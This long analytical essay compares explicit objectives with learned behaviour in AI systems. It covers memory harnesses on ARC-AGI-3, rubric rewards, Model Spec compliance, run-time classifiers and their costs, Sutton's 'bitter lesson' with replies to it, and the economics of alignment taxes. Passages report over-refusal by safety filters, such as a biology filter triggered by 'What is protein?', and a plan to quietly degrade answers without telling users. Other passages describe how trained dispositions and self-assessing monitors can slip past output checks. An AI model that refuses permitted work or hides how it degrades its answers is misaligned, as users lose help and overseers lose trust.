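The helpers that tested and reviewed the work come closest to a separate critic, and they helped most. But they also investigated how the program should behave, so the gain can't be attributed to criticism alone.

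ARC-AGI-3 illustrates how much memory can matter. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its scores depend partly on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the model's results on two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

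| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Even with no reasoning effort, the model scored far higher with the Provider Adapter than it did in its best result on the Standard harness, and at a lower cost. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long.

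Neither setup gave the model a written goal or a score to optimise, and the model had to infer from each game what counted as winning, so the gap does not come from where the objective is placed. If researchers compared a workflow that discarded its reasoning with an agent that kept it, they could easily attribute to training a gain that came from memory.

Condensing an agent's history helped on ARC-AGI-3, where the alternative was to lose the oldest messages completely, but it hurt in Hu and colleagues' tests, where the basic agent had been keeping detailed requirements that it needed later.

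The better memory on ARC-AGI-3 made the agent harder to inspect. On the Standard harness, people can read everything the model carries forward, though Astra wrote its notes in its own dense shorthand. The Provider Adapter preserves private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. If the delivery company used a similar setup for its claims agent, it could read the $50 limit in the instruction and every refund the agent made, but not the reasoning that connected them.

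## An objective in training and a checker at run time

The delivery company can write down how its assistant should treat customers, but nobody can read those rules in the model's weights. Developers of language-model assistants commonly accept this limit. They write rules, turn them into a grader, train the model on the grader's scores, and add a filter that can block the finished model's replies but not improve them. The checked delivery robot and Waymo's cars, with their validation layer, also work this way.

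### From a written rule to a change in the weights

Developers have to build the grader. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that a board game has a winner, but generating text doesn't itself show whether a reply is good, so the reward has to come from data. One popular method is the rubric, a list of criteria with points attached.

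Suppose the company's rule is that replies about late parcels should be useful and polite. An employee turns this into a rubric with 3 points for a new delivery time, 2 for the reason and 1 for an apology. A second language model, the judge, reads each reply and decides which criteria it meets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as

r(x, y) = w₁ s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K s(c_K, x, y)

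where x is the customer's message, y is the reply, w is the weight of each criterion c, and s is the judge's score for it.

The model writes four replies to the same customer. The first gives the time and the reason and scores 5. The second gives only the time and scores 3. The third gives the reason and an apology and also scores 3. The last only apologises and scores 1. Training compares each score with the average of the other three, so it makes the first reply more likely and the last less likely. The two replies that scored 3 don't contribute to the update, because the others also average 3. After many thousands of such updates, the company deploys the model without the rubric.

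Those two middle replies would not be equally useful to a customer. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticise adding up points partly for this reason. They also object that a criterion's points reflect how much it should matter, which may have little to do with how well it separates the replies being compared. If all four replies had apologised, that point would have raised every score equally and taught the model nothing. Their method instead treats the criteria as indicators of one underlying quality, much as statisticians treat exam questions. Across four sets of tasks, a model of 4 billion weights scored 1.7 points higher with this method than with the standard training method. The gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard criteria in medicine and science. The drawback is that an employee can no longer work out a reply's reward by adding up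 the points she wrote.

Rubrics seem to train models well. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that they clearly outperformed overall ratings on a scale from a judge, and did at least as well as rewards based on reference answers. They can also be cheap to use, with the judge costing about $12 for 50 training steps in a small test in *Autorubric* (2026). The model's average score in that test rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about facts and content remained unmet. A company that looked only at the average could easily mistake better formatting for better answers.

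### How closely models follow their specification

Some developers publish the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec ranges from safety limits that no user can override to defaults for tone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of the models' behavior, and as a document written mainly for people.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short prompts that cover 225 clauses. In one prompt, a developer has told the assistant to answer every message with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The reply complies only if it is a single haiku. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance.

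On 596 prompts, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, o3 80% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. That is about 167 failures for GPT-4o and 66 for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, and a two-point drop on that many prompts could easily be chance, so compliance may have levelled off.

These scores are rough. Guo and Wolfe warn that the scores do not weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise, that the prompts are everyday ones without tricks, and that the older models were trained before the current rules existed. The grader is also one of the models tested, and it scored highest. To guard against errors, the researchers had people label sample replies and checked that the grader agreed with those labels when it used their rubrics.

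Outsiders have less evidence. *SpecEval* (2025) audits 16 models against their own providers' published rules. It also uses the providers' models as judges, so a provider cannot easily dismiss a failure as an outsider's misreading. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds some evidence about how models behave and what processes developers follow, but significant gaps in both.

### A checker is not a maximiser

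The checker that runs beside the finished model influences its replies much less than a maximiser such as best-of-n, whose objective affects every reply. The checker only rejects replies, so a dull one passes as easily as an excellent one.

Suppose 95% of replies pass the checker and the program redraws each failed reply until one passes. Every acceptable reply then becomes 1/0.95 = 1.05 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from the original model is −log 0.95, or 0.05 nats. By contrast, best-of-16 can produce a KL divergence of up to 1.84 nats and make the model's top-scoring replies almost 16 times as likely.

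This matters most when the component is wrong. If a filter mistakenly accepts a misleading reply, customers will see that reply about 5% more often than they would without the filter, whereas a reward model that mistakenly ranks it highest could make them see it up to 16 times as often. A checker can therefore be less accurate than a maximiser and still be safe to use, but it cannot turn a mediocre model into a good one.

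It also takes less compute. If each check takes 3% as much compute as writing a reply, each attempt takes 1.03 times the compute of a reply, and the program makes 1/0.95 attempts on average. The total is 1.03/0.95 = 1.084, an overhead of about 8%. Always running best-of-16 has an overhead of 1,500%, before counting the compute for scoring.

The 8% overhead applies if the program draws again after each rejection and every draw has the same 95% chance of passing. In practice, rejections probably cluster on certain questions. If the filter rejected every reply to 5% of questions and none to the others, and the program gave up after three attempts, the overhead would be 1.03 × 1.10 − 1, or 13%, and the customers who asked those 5% of questions would still have no answer.

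Some deployed assistants don't redraw. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model answers instead. Most of the extra compute then goes to checking, but the user gets a weaker answer.

### What filters cost in compute and wrongful refusals

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from a written "constitution", a list of rules about what the assistant may and may not help with. The first version, in 2025, increased compute by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points, though Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the rise in refusals as statistically insignificant.

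*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four later versions on live traffic.

| Design | Compute, relative to the first row | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for flagged cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for flagged cases | 3.5% | 0.050% |

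Running the larger classifier on only a small share of conversations saves compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, a small classifier that uses about a third of a unit and passes on 10% of traffic brings the total to 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. It passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design for Google's models, with two thresholds that determine which cases go to the more compute-intensive model.

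Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about 32% when measured against the separate classifiers in the table, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Some of the refusals were presumably correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on wrongful refusals.

Even at that rate, wrongful refusals can cost more than the extra computing. If a reply costs 1 cent to generate, a 1% overhead adds 0.01 cents. If each wrongful refusal takes $5 of an employee's time, a 0.05% rate of wrongful refusals adds an average of 0.25 cents per reply, 25 times as much.

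Fable 5 had much broader filters, because Anthropic chose to launch it with almost all biology questions blocked. The filters triggered in under 5% of sessions, which is not comparable to a share of queries because a session can contain many queries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a fallback to the weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark was 100%.

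Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Competition evidently puts pressure on checkers, though in this case the pressure came from wrongful flags rather than computing costs.

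### What people can read, edit and verify

| Where the written rule is used | What people can read | How they verify it | When an edit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time objective in a planner | The score, if its inputs have plain meanings | Recalculate the score of any action | At the next decision |
| Rubric or specification used in training | The rules, but not what the model learned | Grade samples of its behaviour | After more training, perhaps months later |
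| Classifier trained on written rules | The rules and each verdict | Test it on known cases | After days or weeks |
| Classifier that reads the rules each time | The rules, each verdict and the written reasoning | Test it on known cases | At the next request |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) shows what it takes to edit a trained classifier. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. These steps changed only the classifier, so they did not put Fable 5's other abilities at risk.

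Smaller changes can happen faster. The protein question got a normal answer within days. Anthropic had also planned to weaken Fable 5's answers about building advanced language models, without telling users that it was doing so. After an outcry, it changed the plan the day after launch. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its promise that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly go to the weaker model.

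The last row of the table describes OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which presents two models that read a developer's policy with each request and reason about whether a message breaks it. Developers can revise the policy without retraining the models. But Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* notes OpenAI's acknowledgement that classifiers trained on large datasets can still perform better. The delivery company might use such a model for rules that change every month and train a classifier for the few that never change.

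A developer can also use different filters for different customers. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and to approved organisations as Mythos 5, which has some filters removed.

### Whether the written objective still governs

The main argument for this compromise is that it takes little extra compute. A filter can add about 1%, far less than always running best-of-16, and the main model keeps the abilities its training gave it. The public can read the rules, and recent models follow them in nearly nine out of ten test cases. The filter covers the small set of harms that the developer most wants to prevent, and engineers can correct it without changing the main model.

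The objection is that a written rule stops guiding the model once training ends. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training lags behind changes to the document, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. For example, a robot meant to avoid people might learn to avoid shop doors instead.

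Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so Anthropic expects Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5. Fable 5's filters change which requests it answers, but not the dispositions behind its answers.

How much this matters depends on whether a single output can reveal the harm. A filter can recognise a reply that promises an unauthorised refund. But suppose training has taught the assistant to steer customers towards vouchers, so that 45% accept one, compared with 30% if it presented the options neutrally. Every message could be accurate and polite, and so pass the filter. The company would find the problem only by comparing thousands of conversations.

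Monitors that read whole conversations partly serve as run-time checkers. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system, running since June 2026, in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying but does not block anything. On Fable 5, it finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the 1% refers to harmless conversations, there would be about 13 false alarms for every harmful conversation correctly flagged. Because the model assesses itself, it may also miss harmful activity that its training taught it to regard as normal.

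The delivery robot's penalty for closeness poses the same difficulty, because it builds up over an hour in which no single movement is wrong. Engineers could give the robot's checker a memory and a limit of 60 seconds near people per hour. On the shopping street, the trained policy would reach that limit in 18 minutes, after delivering about four parcels, and the checker would then block any movement that brought the robot close to people. A planner with the same limit could predict this and start in the back lanes, where it would spend 40 seconds near people and deliver all 10 parcels.

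## The bitter lesson argument

A planner's written score, a map of pedestrians and a checker's speed limit all contain something that people worked out in advance. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case that systems relying on such parts are outperformed in the long run. If his argument covers every part that people design, an explicit objective will eventually hold an agent back, however useful it is now.

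### The argument and its cases

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws on 70 years of AI research. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available over slightly more time than a typical research project takes.
2. Building in human knowledge improves a system at first. The gains then level off, and the added complexity makes it harder for the system to use extra computation.
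3. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
4. Systems based on search and learning therefore overtake systems based on human knowledge, and researchers should build in only the methods for discovering knowledge.

Suppose a hand-designed system starts 300 rating points ahead of a learned one. Each doubling of computation adds 20 points to the hand-designed system and 60 to the learned one, so the learned one catches up after 300/40 = 7.5 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, that takes about 11 years. A researcher who compared them after a three-year project would find the hand-designed system still 220 points ahead and might conclude that the built-in knowledge was worth adding.

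Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Twenty years later, Go programs that combined search with learning from self-play beat programs built on human insight into the game. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks that learned their own features replaced systems programmed to look for edges and simple shapes.

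### What a designer can fix

The delivery robot's designers could fix three things in advance: knowledge of the domain, such as the fact that the pavement outside a school is crowded at three o'clock; an interface, such as a list of pedestrians and their positions; and the objective, which weighs points for delivering parcels against a penalty for getting close to pedestrians.

"The Bitter Lesson" argues directly against building in domain knowledge. The argument extends naturally to interfaces, because Sutton names space, objects and other agents among the things that researchers should stop describing in simple ways. An interface such as a list of pedestrians describes all three in a simple way.

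The objective is different because search needs a way to score its options. A planner can use more computation to compare more routes, but computation doesn't supply the score. Learning also needs a signal for adjusting the weights. People supplied that signal in all four of Sutton's cases. The rules of chess and Go define a win, and people transcribed the speech and labelled the images that the learned systems trained on.

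This defence works better for objectives used in training than for those used at run time. A lab can train a policy on a written score and then deploy it without the score, which is consistent with the essay's argument. Search at run time is also consistent with that argument, and the strongest chess engines still use search even though networks now play well without it.

Designers can also build their knowledge into an objective. A chess program that counts a queen as nine pawns relies on a belief about how to win, whereas checkmate is the goal itself. The drones that followed a planned timetable had a similar belief built into their objective, which is why they lost to a network rewarded for progress through the gates. The robot's penalty for time near people describes an outcome that people care about. A penalty for leaving the right-hand side of the pavement would be a guess about how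 to achieve that outcome, and the bitter lesson would apply to that guess.

### Sutton's later proposals

Sutton has kept a separate reward in his later work. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, criticise rewards based on human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences such as a student's exam results or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

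No single measurement would suit every user of a general assistant, so they sketch a reward function that users can steer. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward as one number. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reported satisfaction adjusts the network, so a small amount of human feedback can guide a lot of autonomous learning. The agent could also plan with a learned world model that predicts the reward.

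Complaints from residents could adjust the delivery robot's penalty. With a starting penalty of 0.005, the robot would use the shopping street. If complaints raised the penalty above 0.0125, the back lanes would score higher and the robot would switch to them.

Silver and Sutton count this kind of correction as a safety benefit because people could change a bad reward before the agent did much harm. They concede that it does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. A reward network is harder to read than a penalty written in code. The feedback can also mislead, since a robot could reduce complaints by moving to streets where nobody knows how to complain.

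Sutton's OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge", also has a reward, a learned model and planning. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a system in which every component keeps learning after deployment. According to MIT CSAIL's notice for one of Sutton's lectures, the agent also builds its own concepts in five steps. It creates a feature, sets itself the problem of achieving that feature, learns to solve the problem, learns a model of what the solution leads to, and plans with that model.

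For the robot, the feature might be "inside the lift". The robot would practise getting into lifts and learn that doing so takes 40 seconds, 15 of them close to people. Its planner could then compare taking the lift, which carries a penalty of 0.3 points, to using a ramp further away. Engineers would still write the reward, but nobody would write the growing collection of smaller goals. Someone who read the penalty would know what the robot is ultimately scored on but could still be surprised by what it practises.

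OaK is evidence of what Sutton thinks is compatible with the bitter lesson, but not yet that such an agent can compete. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said he had no large-scale examples to show, mainly because researchers cannot yet make networks learn continually without failures such as forgetting. He also said that "an intelligent agent has to be able to tell herself that it's doing well", which makes it hard to read his essay as an attack on objectives.

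His claims about the rest of the field should be treated with some caution. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said no system had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. MuZero and TD-MPC2 both learn a model and plan with it. His co-founder Khurram Javed made the narrower claim that no system does so with abstractions it discovered for itself, which is easier to defend.

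### Gwern's case against tools

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against a different restriction. A tool AI gives advice and leaves the action to a person, while an agent AI acts. Holden Karnofsky, whom the essay quotes, had proposed tools as the natural and safer form of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who can ignore it.

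Gwern's economic argument is that the person becomes the bottleneck. Suppose the robot's planner takes 5 seconds to choose a route and an employee takes 20 seconds to approve it. An infinitely fast planner would cut the total from 25 seconds to 20, but removing the employee would cut it to 5. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the people at first improved on the program's choices. From around 2007, the people's mistakes increasingly decided games.

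Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run will learn more than one given a fixed dataset. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only give advice.

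Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting is useless, and that agents can need much more computation to train. A similar proof would show that an end-to-end network can match any planner, because a large enough network could imitate one. In practice, networks trained to imitate chess searches are still weaker than the searches.

More importantly, the planning robot is already an agent in Gwern's sense, because it acts without approval, and engineers can still read its score. Gwern's examples include programs that search for the output with the highest score at run time. If Gwern's argument is right, companies will drop human approval, but it gives much less reason to expect them to drop explicit objectives. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that labs are making their systems more agent-like because users want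 it.

### Whether people can write down their aims

Gwern also notes that designers cannot write a simple loss function for some tasks, because people only recognise a good result when they see it. With Sutton's essay, this becomes an argument against written objectives. Sutton holds that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple descriptions of them. People's aims are among those contents, and a written score is a simple description of those aims. If Sutton is right, a system that learns people's aims from a lot of data should overtake one that follows a formula. Tesla's head of AI gave a practical version of this argument when he explained why the company had abandoned its modular design.

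The argument is convincing against using short formulas as objectives for complicated behaviour, such as driving. It does not show that the objective has to be built into the policy. A reward model can have billions of weights, learn from millions of judgements and improve with more computation, and engineers can still test or replace it separately from the policy. However, people cannot read it as they can a short formula.

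Aims also differ from the facts in Sutton's examples. A delivery robot can learn from experience whether pedestrians step aside, and more computation helps it learn faster. But it cannot learn from that experience how many parcels a minute of discomfort is worth, because that depends on what people want. Somebody has to supply that information through a number, a demonstration or a complaint, and more computation can only help the robot use it better.

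### Brooks on total cost

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning only moves human ingenuity into designing network architectures, training procedures and datasets. Even the image networks Sutton admires have a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, which would take vastly more computation to learn from scratch. Brooks also describes a network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign. People know stop signs are red, and he thinks building in a way to recognise colours under different lighting would be no more of a cheat than labelling millions of extra pictures.

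His last objections concern hardware. Some computer architects, he writes, had reported that the time needed to double the computation on a chip was growing from one year towards twenty. In the earlier example, the learned system would then need 150 years to catch up, unless its developers bought more chips. Computers in self-driving cars also used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. This energy objection also applies to run-time planning, because a battery-powered robot that searches at every step uses more energy than one with a distilled policy.

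Brooks concludes that people should judge a method by all the resources it uses, including human work. By that standard, a short written objective can do well because it can save work. An operator who chooses the back lanes shows only that the penalty should be above 0.0125, whereas an engineer can write 0.02 in one line. But the saving disappears if she then spends years adding terms for rare situations. A reader's comment under the post suggests a useful test: whether built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. A limit on time near people passes if the limit is right, but a fixed route through the lanes fails because it rules out the detour needed when the lanes are flooded.

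Sutton's later view is closer to this than his essay's reputation suggests. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but that researchers who are fond of their own knowledge tend to neglect learning.

### Separate services and a separate cost

Eric Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI does not have to be an agent with its own goals. He treats AI systems as services that perform tasks. Companies could automate research, design and testing as separate services, which could then improve each other without any one of them running the whole process. In his view, agents are one class of product among many, and progress does not depend on them (quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*).

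A delivery company that followed Drexler's design might buy one service that forecasts crowds, another that proposes routes and a third that scores the routes against the company's penalty. People could inspect and replace each one. But the services need interfaces, and Sutton's argument does count against those. If the crowd forecast reports only the number of people, the scoring service cannot account for the fact that they are children. Drexler's design also suits bounded tasks best, whereas a system that runs the whole business with little supervision is an agent.

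LeCun's 2022 design follows Sutton's advice to learn knowledge of the world rather than build it in, but it keeps the objective separate. Its world model learns from observation. Its cost module has an intrinsic cost, which designers set and training cannot change, and a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A configurator module adjusts the system for each task. The agent chooses actions that minimise the predicted cost.

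An agent's behaviour can change even if one of its costs is fixed. Suppose the robot's intrinsic cost includes the 0.02 penalty, and the configurator sets the weight on deliveries. At a weight of 1, the back lanes score 9.2 and the shopping street scores 8. Above 1.6, the shopping street scores higher, although the penalty is the same. To preserve the trade-off, designers would also have to limit how the configurator sets that weight.

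Tests of planners that minimise a cost over a learned model's predictions support part of this design, because a better cost alone can greatly improve a planner if its world model is accurate enough. But those tests measured only whether the planner reached a given state, not whether a permanent cost can keep a capable agent within limits that people care about. According to The Tech, LeCun has raised over a billion dollars for a lab that works on alternatives to language models. This shows that investors take the approach seriously, but not how well it performs.

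### Observations that would decide between the readings

The essay supports a broad reading, that every designed part eventually loses, and a narrow one, that objectives survive but domain knowledge and perhaps interfaces do not. The replies make further claims, most of which experiments could test.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time objectives eventually lose | The gain from search shrinks to nothing as policies get more training | Search still adds as much to larger policies |
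| Interfaces eventually lose | A robot without a map overtakes one with a map as real training data grows | The robot with a map keeps its lead |
| Aims are too complex to write down | People increasingly prefer behaviour trained on a learned reward | A short written score keeps up as world models improve |
| Separate services can replace agents | Customers buy bundles of services even when one agent costs the same | Customers pay more for a single agent |
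| A fixed cost can govern a learning agent | Behaviour follows when engineers change the cost | Learned parts cancel the change |

Sutton's claim is about trends, so researchers would need to repeat each comparison at several amounts of computation to test it. The household robots with maps beat the end-to-end robot by a wide margin, but only at one scale and with training images from simulation, so that result cannot refute his claim. Chess is a better test because its records span decades of faster computers and larger networks. A better network made the Leela chess engine stronger while it still used search, which counts against the broad reading of Sutton's claim, at least in a game with a perfect simulator and a fixed objective.

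## How large a penalty competition allows

Sutton's argument is about which designs win over decades. In the meantime, a company that sells a planner with a written score has to survive against rivals whose prices fall every few months. Its chances depend on how far behind the extra cost puts it and how much customers care about the gap.

### Turning extra cost into time

The price of AI work of a given quality keeps falling, so a design that costs more is like one that arrives late. Suppose a rival answers customers' questions about late parcels for 1 cent each, and this price falls by a factor of g every year. A design that costs k times as much answers them for k cents today. If its price falls at the same rate, it costs k/gᵗ cents after t years, which equals 1 cent when

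t = ln k / ln g

With k = 1.3 and g = 5, the design reaches the rival's current price after 0.163 years, or about two months. By then the rival will be cheaper, so the design stays about two months behind as long as k and g stay the same.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated g from the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, so a model that reasons at length counts as expensive even if each token is cheap. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

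| Extra cost of the design | Time behind if g = 5 | Time behind if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, like Anthropic's latest classifiers | 2 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 30% | 2.0 months | 1.4 months |
| 100%, like always using best-of-2 | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 1,500%, like always using best-of-16 | 21 months | 14 months |

On these figures, a checker barely delays a product, and a 30% penalty delays it less than ordinary overruns delay many software projects. Heavy search at every decision puts a company more than a year behind.

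The formula holds only if the penalty stays constant. If rivals' costs fall fivefold a year and the explicit design's fall only fourfold, the ratio of its costs to theirs grows by a quarter every year, and a 10% penalty becomes 115% in three years. This is Sutton's argument expressed in prices, and a company that measured its penalty only once would miss the growth.

The dollar penalty can shrink or grow even if the percentage stays the same. A 30% penalty on a 1-cent answer is 0.3 cents, and after a year at g = 5 it is 0.06 cents, too little for most customers to notice. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3 to 18 times a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. A buyer who always wants the best model and pays a 30-cent penalty on a $1 task this year would, at the same percentage, pay a penalty of 90 cents to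 $5.40 next year.

### Why the price series disagree

The lag is only as reliable as the estimate of g, and estimates of g differ widely. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of ability fitted to benchmark scores. Zhu found that the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, which makes g about 1.7. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. In an earlier Epoch AI series, with data to early 2025, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

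| Price series | g | Time behind with a 10% penalty | Time behind with a doubled cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, average list price per token at constant ability | 1.7 | 2.2 months | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest-scoring models | 1.7 | 2.2 months | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest-scoring models | 31 | 10 days | 2.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13 | 2 weeks | 3.2 months |
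| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 40 | 9 days | 2.3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models each series tracks. Zhu's index averages over all the models on sale, while Epoch's earlier series follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. A company has to compete with the cheapest adequate rival, so the series showing faster price declines are probably closer to the right g. They are also noisier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate g at 5.3 for science questions, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5, so a doubled cost could equal anywhere from 3.4 to 9.3 months of price decline. For software repair, the interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall.

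Zhu's price index fell unevenly. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the market, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. If prices stay flat, g is 1 and waiting never makes up for even a 10% penalty. Zhu also could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell at all, mainly because the available token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026.

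Language model prices are also a poor guide for robots. If a delivery robot's planning software stays the same, only cheaper chips reduce its cost. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that computing hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year, so g is about 1.4 and a doubled cost puts the robot almost two years behind. Spending more on compute can't make up for some penalties, such as slow reactions.

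### How far behind a product can be and still sell

Customers will use a product that trails the best, as they do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the most capable open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. On Epoch's index of general ability, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

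The lag is longer on other measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber abilities and about 7 months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that the outside companies hosting open models may make them look worse in private tests.

With g between 5 and 10, a four-month lag corresponds to a cost penalty of 71% to 115%. A design that doubles the cost of every answer is therefore about as far behind as the open-weight models are. It would be in a weaker competitive position, however, because open-weight models make up for their lag with low prices and customers can run them on their own machines. A planner that costs twice as much would need some other advantage.

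### What customers do about price and quality

Leike worries about a 10% penalty because a company can replace one language model with another very cheaply. He argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that a small price difference could therefore lose a developer a lot of customers in the long run.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied actual purchases using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. They compared prices from day to day across companies that hosted the same model and estimated a price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 1% higher price reduces use by slightly more than 1%.

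If the elasticity is 1.1 and a company passes on a 10% cost penalty in full, it sells about 10% fewer tokens at a 10% higher price. Its revenue, total costs and profit each fall by about 1%. If the elasticity were 5, it would sell 38% fewer tokens and lose 32% of its profit, which is closer to what Leike fears.

The measured figure supports the milder case, even though OpenRouter's users should be unusually quick to switch, because the service routes requests by price. But Demirer and colleagues measured short-run responses, could not fully separate the effect of prices from other influences on demand, and call their estimates preliminary. Leike's claim is about the long run, when customers have had time to rewrite their software. The long-run response matters most in this calculation, and nobody has yet measured it well.

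Other findings suggest that price has little effect on which model buyers choose. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet their share of tokens on OpenRouter stayed below 30%. If a 90% saving fails to win over most buyers, a 10% penalty seems unlikely to drive them away. In any given month, more than half of firms used a single model, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* adds that a new model mostly does not draw its users from other developers' models. These habits protect a company that already has customers, but make it harder for a new company to sell agents with a designed objective.

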